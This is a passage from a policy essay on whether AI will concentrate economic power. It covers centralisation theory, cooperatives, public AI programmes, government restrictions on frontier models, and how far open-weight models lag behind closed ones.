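A headquarters that can handle only four of ten cafés has to triple the value of its managers' effort to be sure of doing better than local owners. If AI lets it handle all ten, it only has to raise that value by a quarter.

The fall is so steep partly because of the harsh assumption that if headquarters cannot process a café, its manager gets no return from working with headquarters alone. If headquarters could run such cafés in the ordinary way, with no coordination gain, the threshold for four cafés would be about 1.6 rather than 3.1. Central ownership would then have been attractive long before AI, and the extra processing power would change less.

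Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership always yields more above the threshold and may still yield more below it. With two cafés and a λ of 1.5, for example, the managers would have slightly less reason to invest under central ownership ($15 against $16), but headquarters' own investments could make up the difference if they mattered a great deal.

The conditions also concern efficiency, not liberty. By that standard, an arrangement that earns $101 under one owner is better than one that earns $100 under ten, regardless of what the ten would prefer or how the one uses the resulting power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect concentrated wealth to buy political influence, and they warn that companies whose AI answers people's questions will become gatekeepers of public debate. They also fear that people will invest less in their own education if it earns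 them less, which could weaken democracy.

### Evidence from shops

The clearest examples of centralisation come from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that scheduled when each shop would mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock.

According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across American private industry, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger.

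The two company histories are good evidence that computers can move decisions from a shop to a head office. The market shares are much weaker evidence about AI, because most of the change happened before modern AI existed, and large chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk. National figures can also be misleading, because most of the rise in retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, so shoppers in a given town may have as many rival stores as before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

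### Knowledge that may stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions might stay dispersed. Machines may never record everything people know, especially about rare cases. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover that may wait 21 minutes for a reply from Earth has to decide for itself. Governments can block mergers or require a licensed human to decide, and many people may want a human judge even if a machine would judge better.

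In slides for a talk on the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) doubt that these forces will be enough. They argue that even with physical limits, an economy could still be "vastly more centralized than today", and that denying that AI can learn what people know amounts to denying that it will be transformative.

Critics of this argument think central planners will always lack some knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. The manager could not list the cues that prompted this suspicion, and anyone who recorded the meeting to train an AI would first have to decide which cues mattered. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who doubts that anyone can collect enough data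 to predict systems whose parts influence one another.

A better objection, also from Hayek, is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company launched the Walkman in 1979 because its co-founder Akio Morita believed people would want one. A bigger survey would not have helped, since many people wanted a Walkman only once it existed. But Morita was at the top of a large company and overruled his colleagues, so the example supports having many firms that can try things rather than leaving decisions to local managers.

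A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute correctly observed that it rules out a totally planned economy but not a much more centralised one. The second possibility is the one that matters for AI power, because five companies could control most of what AI does while leaving the price system intact.

### Whether AI also strengthens the local manager

The economist Avi Goldfarb, discussing the paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could just as easily disperse decisions. He points out that much of a chain's success comes from knowledge at headquarters, such as how to market a product or manage suppliers, while local managers often just follow a manual. If AI can copy what headquarters knows, an independent café could forecast demand and plan its stock as well as a chain does, and would no longer need to join one. Goldfarb cites an experiment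 in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. He also expects the technology to spread quickly, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

In the model, this means a higher α. If managers of two cafés can achieve 60% of the value alone instead of 20%, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Even if they could achieve all of it alone, the threshold would be only 4 with two cafés, and it would approach 2 as the number of cafés grew, if headquarters could process them all. Capable local managers therefore keep their independence only where the gain from coordination is modest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect central control to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another.

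Goldfarb's examples of dispersal are less reassuring than they seem. Millions of small sellers on Amazon's marketplace and Shopify make their own business decisions, but the platforms set the terms on which they trade. Similarly, cheap AI could produce millions of independent firms that all rely on the same few model developers. Goldfarb says that competition between models, and rules that permit open models, would limit the developers' power. He also warns that wider access to AI would give more people dangerous tools.

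### How well AI systems work together

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a newer theory paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that the outcome depends on which of AI's abilities improves. It separates competence, how well a worker does a task, from coordination, how well workers combine their efforts. Human firms stop growing when an extra worker would add less than the firm loses to the resulting meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. More competent workers produce more at any firm size, but they do not change the best size.

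Better coordination increases the most productive size of a firm. In the paper's worked example, the most productive number of workers is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c measures how well they coordinate. That gives six workers when c is 0.75, which is typical of the human specialists in the example, about 17 when c is 0.9, and 174 when c is 0.99. When c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and in a sufficiently large market one giant AI firm takes over. Smaller markets can still support firms that employ people.

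Copies of the same model might eventually pass that point, because they can share everything they know and pursue the same goal. Imas and colleagues judge that today's AI is still fairly poor at coordination. In one study they cite, adding agents to step-by-step planning tasks cut performance by 39% to 70%. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs came from agents working together. If the theory is right, the strongest pressure towards a single firm has not arrived yet, and it could arrive suddenly. The giant firm in the economic model just breaks even because rivals could enter the market, but a real one might be able to keep them out.

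*The Headless Firm* (2026), by Klein and Wieczorek, the founders of a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents called Mantix, predicts the opposite. It argues that shared technical standards will let many small specialists work together without a common owner. Connecting ten firms directly to one another takes 45 connections, but connecting each to a shared standard takes ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use almost the same arithmetic to argue for a headquarters. The saving comes from having a central point of connection, and a standard could serve that purpose as well as an owner could.

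A standard can carry messages, but it cannot assign work or check its quality. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their prediction depends on the cost of checking. If that cost grows faster than the number of specialists on a task, specialists lose their advantage and work returns to large firms. The same happens if one company turns the standard into its own product.

### A headquarters that its members own

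Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare managers who own their cafés with a headquarters that owns every café. They do not consider a headquarters that the managers own together, so applying their results to cooperatives goes beyond the paper.

Running the cafés together produces the coordination gain, no matter who receives the profits. Ten managers could put their cafés and records into a cooperative and let its AI plan menus and orders. Decisions would be central, but the managers could dismiss whoever runs the cooperative. The model also rules out any coalition of managers without headquarters. Real managers could organise and threaten to hire a different headquarters, which would give them a better bargaining position than they have in the model.

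Shared ownership can also weaken incentives to work and invest. If ten members split the profits equally, a manager whose extra hour of work adds $60 in profit gets only $6 of it. The cooperative could pay managers partly by their own café's results, but if the cafés depend on one another, it will be hard to tell how much each manager contributed. A hired chief executive also lacks an owner's incentive to invest, which is one of the main benefits of central ownership in the model.

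The greater difficulty may be that managers could struggle to judge whether the AI is running the business well once it holds the knowledge they used to have. Members will also find it harder to leave if the cooperative keeps their records, so they should insist on keeping usable copies. A cooperative can probably avoid handing control to an outside owner, but it cannot avoid moving many decisions to the centre if AI makes them best there. Its members' power would then depend on their votes and their ability to leave, and much less on what they know.

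### Communities without boundaries, money or authority

Alex Chalmers doubts that communities could build such institutions for AI. In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Chalmers criticises activist groups, such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, that want to move authority over AI to the communities it affects. It is often unclear who belongs to such a community. An AI system that reads hospital scans affects patients, radiologists, nurses and taxpayers, and any rule for deciding which of them may vote will favour some over others.

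Communities also need common technical standards, someone to settle disputes and money for computers. Chalmers argues that voluntary agreement cannot supply these, because communities lack the skills, the legal authority and the funds. Chalmers adds that even if they had all three, changing who owns production would not make it less centralised, a point taken from Karl Marx's criticism of the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Workers who take over a railway, for example, still need a single timetable.

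The complaint about boundaries is fair to proposals that refer vaguely to affected communities, but much weaker against a cooperative with a list of members. The Inference Cooperative has defined voting members, dues and a charter, so people can evidently run a small AI service by voluntary agreement. Nobody has yet trained a frontier model this way, but passengers could own the railway and still run it on one timetable. Marx's point counts against dividing production among many small producers, but has little bearing on whether members could own a central producer if they had the billions it would cost.

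### Professional bodies, insurers and buyers

Chalmers prefers to leave the production of AI unregulated and govern its use through institutions that mostly already exist. Cancer doctors learn what an AI tool gets wrong by using it with patients, so a distant regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that rely on tools its members consider unsafe. An insurer could charge more to doctors who ignore professional guidance, and a hospital's purchasing officer could refuse to buy systems that don't meet it. None of this needs a new law. AI companies would have to answer to many authorities, which are harder to win over than a single regulator.

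The proposal draws partly on Ostrom's work on shared resources. Around Valencia, farmers' associations divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between communities. Chalmers would similarly leave a few problems to governments, such as protecting frontier models' parameters from theft.

This is private governance, and it is more practical than a cooperative in that a professional body does not have to build anything. It can also bargain for all its members at once, for example by requiring an independent audit of any AI tool they use.

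The weakness is that professions have their own interests. A reader at the Cosmos Institute observed that Ostrom's farmers both used a resource and wanted to preserve it, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to keep their jobs. Hayek made a similar objection in 1945, when he described handing planning to organised industries as monopoly. Another reader raised the opposite danger, that medical boards and purchasing officers will go along with AI companies if they would lose business by refusing.

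Insurers have less reason than professional bodies to misstate the danger of an AI tool. An insurer that exaggerates the danger loses customers to rivals, and one that understates it pays more in claims. Professional bodies face no such penalty, so their safety judgements would be more credible if they published their evidence and if insurers' prices were consistent with those judgements.

Chalmers concedes that no number of such institutions can undo the concentration of frontier AI production. This concentration also limits what the institutions can demand. If only three companies make a model good enough to read scans and all three refuse an audit, doctors must accept the refusal or work without one. Professional bodies have far more influence where another supplier exists, and a cooperative running open-weight models could be that supplier for any task that does not need the best model.

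## The case for public provision and public limits

Some tasks do need the best model, and no cooperative has come close to affording the training. Supporters of a public option want governments to pay for it. There is also a case for government limits on shared infrastructure, because people who run an AI service for themselves may tolerate dangers to everyone else.

### Taxes and a mandate

Suppose a training run costs $3 billion. A cooperative with 10,000 members would have to raise $300,000 from each of them, and people who refused to join could still use the model if the members published it. A government could raise the same sum from 150 million taxpayers at $20 each. Taxation solves the free-rider problem that Dixit and Olson found in voluntary agreements, but only by making payment compulsory.

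The security expert Bruce Schneier proposes in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* that the US government fund its own models and offer them alongside corporate ones. Companies would have to match the public models' price, quality and ethical standards, which is the yardstick effect with a state-owned rival. Schneier also wants the public to have a say in whether developers may train on copyrighted work, who gets scarce computing time, and how police forces and hospitals may use AI. A legislature has a mandate to settle such questions for everyone, while a cooperative can settle them only for its members.

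*Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, presents a white paper by Bertelsmann Stiftung and Open Future. The white paper defines public AI infrastructure as open to everyone, directed at stated public purposes and under democratic control. Few systems would meet all three conditions, so it ranks them on six levels, from commercial services with some public features to public control of everything from chips to applications. Under its proposals, governments would secure computing time for open-source developers, build datasets for languages with little training text, and fund open models as close to the frontier as possible.

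Schneier and the white paper differ on whether public AI should compete with companies. The article says public AI should reduce dependence on commercial suppliers, especially in schools and hospitals, rather than compete. That goal costs less, but a public model that few customers would choose puts little pressure on companies' prices. The article also favors building models near the frontier, which would bring governments into competition with companies anyway, at a similar cost.

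In an August 2026 interview with Mother Jones, B Cavello of the Aspen Institute suggested requiring data centres to set aside 20% of their capacity for public purposes. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so 20% of their share would be about 14% of the total, probably at least as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### What governments have built

Existing public programmes are far smaller than that.

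| | Size | Who sets the rules | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (United States) | Equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 | The National Science Foundation, with other federal agencies | About 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years |
| EuroHPC (Europe) | 30,324 graphics chips in January 2026, with 27,104 more to come | A board of the European Commission, 37 states and three private members | 2,334 projects since December 2021, not all of them in AI |
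| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion parameters | An open research collaboration, using a French public supercomputer | Anyone may download it, under a licence that bans certain harmful uses |
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion parameters in the larger version | Two universities and the national supercomputing centre | Anyone may download it or use it free through the Public AI Inference Utility |

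The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on computers that agencies and companies provide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated its size in 2024 and noted that Meta alone planned to buy 350,000 H100 chips that year. One ageing supercomputer supplied 87.5% of NAIRR's capacity and was due to close within months. The computing time allocated to AI projects totalled 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the amount used to train Grok 4.

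The National Science Foundation (NSF) has added newer machines since then, but Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in January 2026 that the agency would be "priced out of" the highest-end capacity, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have access to the next level down, close enough to the top that promising ideas can progress to larger tests.

The difficulty is partly political. AIP reported that a government task force recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion to NAIRR, but that the pilot began with existing agency budgets and contributions from companies. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center won $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That will pay for coordination, training and user support, but not for many chips. Congress has still not made the programme permanent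 in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

Europe has spent more. EuroHPC, an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with national governments, supports 19 AI Factories, which give start-ups and small firms free computing time and advice. Agence Europe's *Six new AI factories added to Europe's artificial intelligence development network* (2025) puts the commitment at €2.6 billion. Even if every current and planned EuroHPC chip matched an H100, which the older ones do not, the total would be about 3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. EuroHPC JU (2026) reports awards of 145 million node hours, where a node is roughly one server. The average project received enough to run a hundred servers for 26 days, which is plenty for adapting a model but far too little to train a leading one.

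The European Commission now wants up to seven much larger "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, EuroHPC and 18 member states would buy computing time from the sites. Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) reports that bids to build the large sites were due by 3 December 2026, and bids for medium-sized ones are due by 4 February 2027. The first sites could be running in 2028.

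Public computers have also produced complete models. More than a thousand researchers collaborated on BLOOM, which was trained on 366 billion tokens, according to its 2022 paper. By the standard estimate of training compute, that took 3.9 × 10²³ operations, slightly fewer than Covenant-72B required. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and its makers published their data, methods and parameters. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 13 times as many as Covenant-72B's. This is good evidence for the argument about money, since a small country's public supercomputer did far more computation than the network of volunteers and paid contributors behind Covenant-72B. Even so, training Grok 4 took about 80 times as much compute as training Apertus.

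### What members could add

Users have little power over these programmes. NAIRR's new operations centre will run a user forum and collect feedback, but the agencies decide. Applicants must work through an organisation based in the United States, finish within 12 months and make their results openly available, according to the NAIRR Pilot. Those rules are sensible for research grants but would not suit a clinic that needs an AI service every day and has to keep its patients' records private.

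Voters can in principle change the rules, but an election settles hundreds of issues at once, and few people will choose a party for its policy on research computing. Members of the Inference Cooperative have more direct control because they can vote on its policies, help dismiss its manager or stop paying dues. The cooperative also has some protection from politics because it does not depend on one government's budget. NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025, and a future Congress could end NAIRR. However, public funding provides far more computing than the cooperative does.

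### Dangers that fall on outsiders

Money would not solve the problem of misuse. If someone uses a shared AI service to plan an attack, most of the victims will have no vote in how the service is run, so even a perfectly democratic cooperative may be less careful than the public would like. For a similar reason, Krier accepts that the state must forbid catastrophic acts.

Having many independent owners makes control harder. If 20 networks each have a 95% chance of turning away a determined attacker, the chance that all 20 do is only 36%. A service that can survive the loss of its largest contributor protects members from being cut off, but it can also survive a justified attempt by the authorities to shut it down.

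How much this matters depends on what the models can help people do, and the evidence is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance easily explains.

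The trial is only partly reassuring about those models. The percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

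Anthropic's assessments of its newer models are less comforting. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns known weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the second judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. The company's assessments are partly precautionary and do not show that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic can monitor its customers and block requests, but nobody can do that for a model on someone else's computer. The best open-weight models are only some months behind, so people may soon be able to download one with similar abilities.

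A developer can try to remove dangerous skills before releasing a model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, took cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it published in November 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Users cannot switch off this removal as they could a filter, but they can still train the published model on hacking material themselves.

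### Building defences instead

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue against restricting access to AI in The Intelligence Curse. The title is their name for the danger, which Hadshar also describes, that governments will neglect their citizens once AI produces most of their revenue. Putting AI under one authority would make this neglect more likely, and they doubt that the authority would later give up its power. They would rather make the world safe enough for many people to have strong AI.

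For biology, their plan includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking who placed them, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and killing germs in ventilation systems with ultraviolet light. For computer security, AI could rewrite old software and help prove that new code is free of certain faults. They expect no single defence to be reliable, but if three independent defences each stop 80% of attacks, fewer than one attack in a hundred gets through. That figure is too low if an attacker's AI can find ways past all three.

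Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that society should speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, partly because places that are easy to defend have less need of a strong central power. Switzerland, with its mountains, is one of his examples. In *Balance of power* (2025), he also supports rules that make large organisations' technology spread, such as the European Union's requirement for a common charging port.

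Timing is the main weakness of this approach. A cooperative can offer a new open-weight model within days of its release, but a water company may take years to replace its old software. Drago and Laine see the greatest technical danger in old code at organisations with little expertise. Their plan also relies heavily on government. They want states to fund the defences on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production, and to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. The dispute is therefore more about whether state limits should apply to AI models or to the other things an attacker would need than about whether the state should set limits at all.

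### When the state is the danger

A government with power over AI models may misuse it, and can act quickly, as the United States did in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

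Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. An anonymous White House official said that the government had used export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

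Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. The company had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers could not tell what the government would require of them.

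Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that other companies understood the threat. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a general release. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president with this power could secretly give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The government finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

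Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real motive was the government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The public evidence cannot settle the motive, but it does show that one department could, in one evening, remove a product with hundreds of millions of users without first showing its reasons to anyone outside the government.

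The episode also complicates the case for public provision. A cooperative that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it, and so might a federal AI service, whose managers would answer to the same president. A cooperative using open-weight models on European computers would have carried on. But it would also have carried on if the model had been open-weight and as dangerous as the government said.

### Limits from the state, services from members

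The state could pay for some of the computing and set a few limits while members run the services. Under the gigafactory scheme, governments will buy computing time from sites that others run. They could give some of that time to universities and cooperatives and let boards elected by users divide it. A government could still apply pressure by threatening to stop paying, so each service would need enough income from dues to keep a smaller version running. Cavello draws a comparison with electricity, where people can rely on a public utility and also own batteries and generators.

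Limits on physical materials interfere least with privately governed shared infrastructure. A rule that DNA suppliers must screen their orders works no matter which AI model an attacker uses, and it gives officials no say over who may run an AI service. Cyberattacks have no equivalent bottleneck, so limits on them have to apply to models or computers.

For open-weight models, those limits have to come early. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters. Export controls then work only at certain points in the supply chain. A government could require tests for a short list of catastrophic abilities before publication and let cooperatives run any model that passed. That is a form of licensing, with the dangers Conner describes, so the tests would need public standards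 and a right of appeal.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggests that large AI computers could require new signatures every week from three international bodies. If the bodies withheld them, all these machines would stop together, cutting the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. This would make it hard for officials to use the system to punish one company or favour another. But a shutdown would also stop hospitals' computers and cooperatives' servers, so the three bodies would probably hesitate even in a serious emergency. Buterin offers the proposal only in case legal liability for AI harms proves too weak.

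For narrower orders, the Atlantic Council article recommends published criteria, a notice period and a way to appeal. A technical agency would review the model, and the Commerce Department could restrict it only on that agency's written finding. Congress would receive the government's evidence of broad, continuing harm within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Conner would add court review and a possible congressional override.

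The 30-day limit would have made no difference in June, because the restrictions ended sooner. The requirement for a written finding might have helped, since Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence. A cooperative would need such protection more than Anthropic did, because it would have fewer lawyers and could lose most of its members during a month without service. The Atlantic Council article concedes that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, but the statute would give courts a clear standard to enforce.

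## Whether shared institutions depend on the companies they are meant to check

A law that protected a cooperative from sudden government orders would still not supply it with good models. The Inference Cooperative and the Public AI Inference Utility run models that others publish, using chips from a handful of companies. Sceptics conclude that such services can restrain the industry only as far as the industry allows. Supporters think the published models are already good enough and come from enough sources.

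A shared institution can avoid depending directly on the companies it is meant to check by running a rival's model. A cooperative that runs Kimi, for example, relies on Moonshot, which wants to take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic. This arrangement can work as long as the leaders' rivals publish models good enough to compete.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first matched today's best open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the lag was 93 days.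 It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This estimate favors open models because it counts them as level with a closed model unless the closed one is clearly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

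The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new work.

Estimates of the lag in hacking skills fall in between. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used newer models and a different index.

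Lags are easier to interpret than differences in points. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) put Kimi three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind. Closed developers had released new models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index's tests, so the two figures may not be comparable.

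### What a lag of six months means

The testing organisation METR rates AI models by the length of the longest tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. At that rate, the length grows about 3.2-fold in six months, so a model six months behind the best could manage tasks of about eight and a half hours.

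| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight model | Difference in task length at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days | 1.8-fold |
| Many tests combined, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | 2.2-fold, or 3.2-fold |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 2.2-fold to 3.8-fold |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | 3.2-fold to 3.8-fold |
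| Secret tests, spring 2026 (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months | 4.7-fold to 6.9-fold |

The last column is a rough conversion, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and progress elsewhere may be slower. It also depends heavily on how quickly task length grows. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated in September that the length of tasks closed models can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At that rate, a six-month lag would mean a twofold difference in task length. Open developers could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what their models can do widens.

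### Models that stay inside the laboratories

All these comparisons use public models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and saw scores for three private models that were better than any public one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the oldest finished training in July. METR's assessment describes the position in October, so Anthropic's public models were then at least two months behind its private ones. If the same is true of other leading developers, every lag in the table is about two months too short. A six-month lag would then be eight months, or nearly a fivefold difference in task length.

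The private models may also widen the gap. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up came from AI doing research work. Employees with access to the best private model said it made them about 12 times as productive, though that figure comes from interviews and informal polls. A cooperative can't buy this help. But the public record doesn't yet show open models falling much further behind. Before October 2025 their general lag averaged three months, and in early 2026 it averaged four, while AISI found that their lag in hacking skills was shrinking.

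Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Whether the supply of open models could stop

In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its 2.4 trillion parameters private. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba's policy had already been inconsistent. Epoch AI's data list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's interface. Alibaba then published the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max in 2026 under a licence that restricts commercial use. A cooperative that charges dues would have to find out whether it counts as a commercial user under this licence.

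Meta has changed course more sharply. For years it published its Llama models, and many smaller developers built on them. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which customers can use only through Meta's interface.

The most likely reason is financial, since a developer that gives its model away must make money from something else. The research firm RedMonk examined these business models in September, and @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises the results in Japanese. IBM uses its open models to sell consulting, Nvidia to sell chips, and Alibaba and Google to attract cloud customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek have less to sell alongside their models, but they benefit from Chinese state support, including a fund of about $8 billion. RedMonk also found that developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its parameters, increasingly for commercial reasons. The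 supply of free models therefore depends partly on Chinese industrial policy, which no cooperative can influence.

American policy is a further risk. In July 2026 the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models or sanction the models' makers. Within days, 235 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Those two signatures suggest that some leading developers don't see open models as a threat worth suppressing.

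If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, cooperatives could keep Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. New open models would then come mainly from American companies. Their best, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on 3 December, nearly twice Kimi's lag. If everyone stopped publishing, Kimi would keep its current abilities but be 15 months behind the closed leaders after a year. At METR's rate of growth, the leaders would then be able to complete tasks eighteen times as long as Kimi could.

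### Whether a shared institution could train a replacement

A shared institution with an unreliable supplier could train its own model, and computing power may be less of an obstacle than the cost of frontier training suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. That is about 12 times what was used for Covenant-72B but slightly less than the Swiss public institutions used for Apertus. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier.

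Apertus has never been among the strongest open models, although its makers had enough computing power to train one. The difference must lie largely in how Moonshot designed its model, chose its training text and did the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Moonshot also needed computing power for experiments, which is not included in the estimate. A shared institution would have to compete for people with these skills against the companies it is meant to check. That would be expensive, but much cheaper than matching the frontier.

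Moonshot and its Chinese rivals may also have trained their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. American officials accuse Chinese developers of this, but Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* treats the charge as unproven. If distillation explains much of the progress of open models, they depend on the leading developers, who could slow that progress by selling access to fewer customers. An institution that wanted independence from those developers would have to reach similar quality without distillation, and no public evidence shows how much harder that would be.

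### Computers and chips

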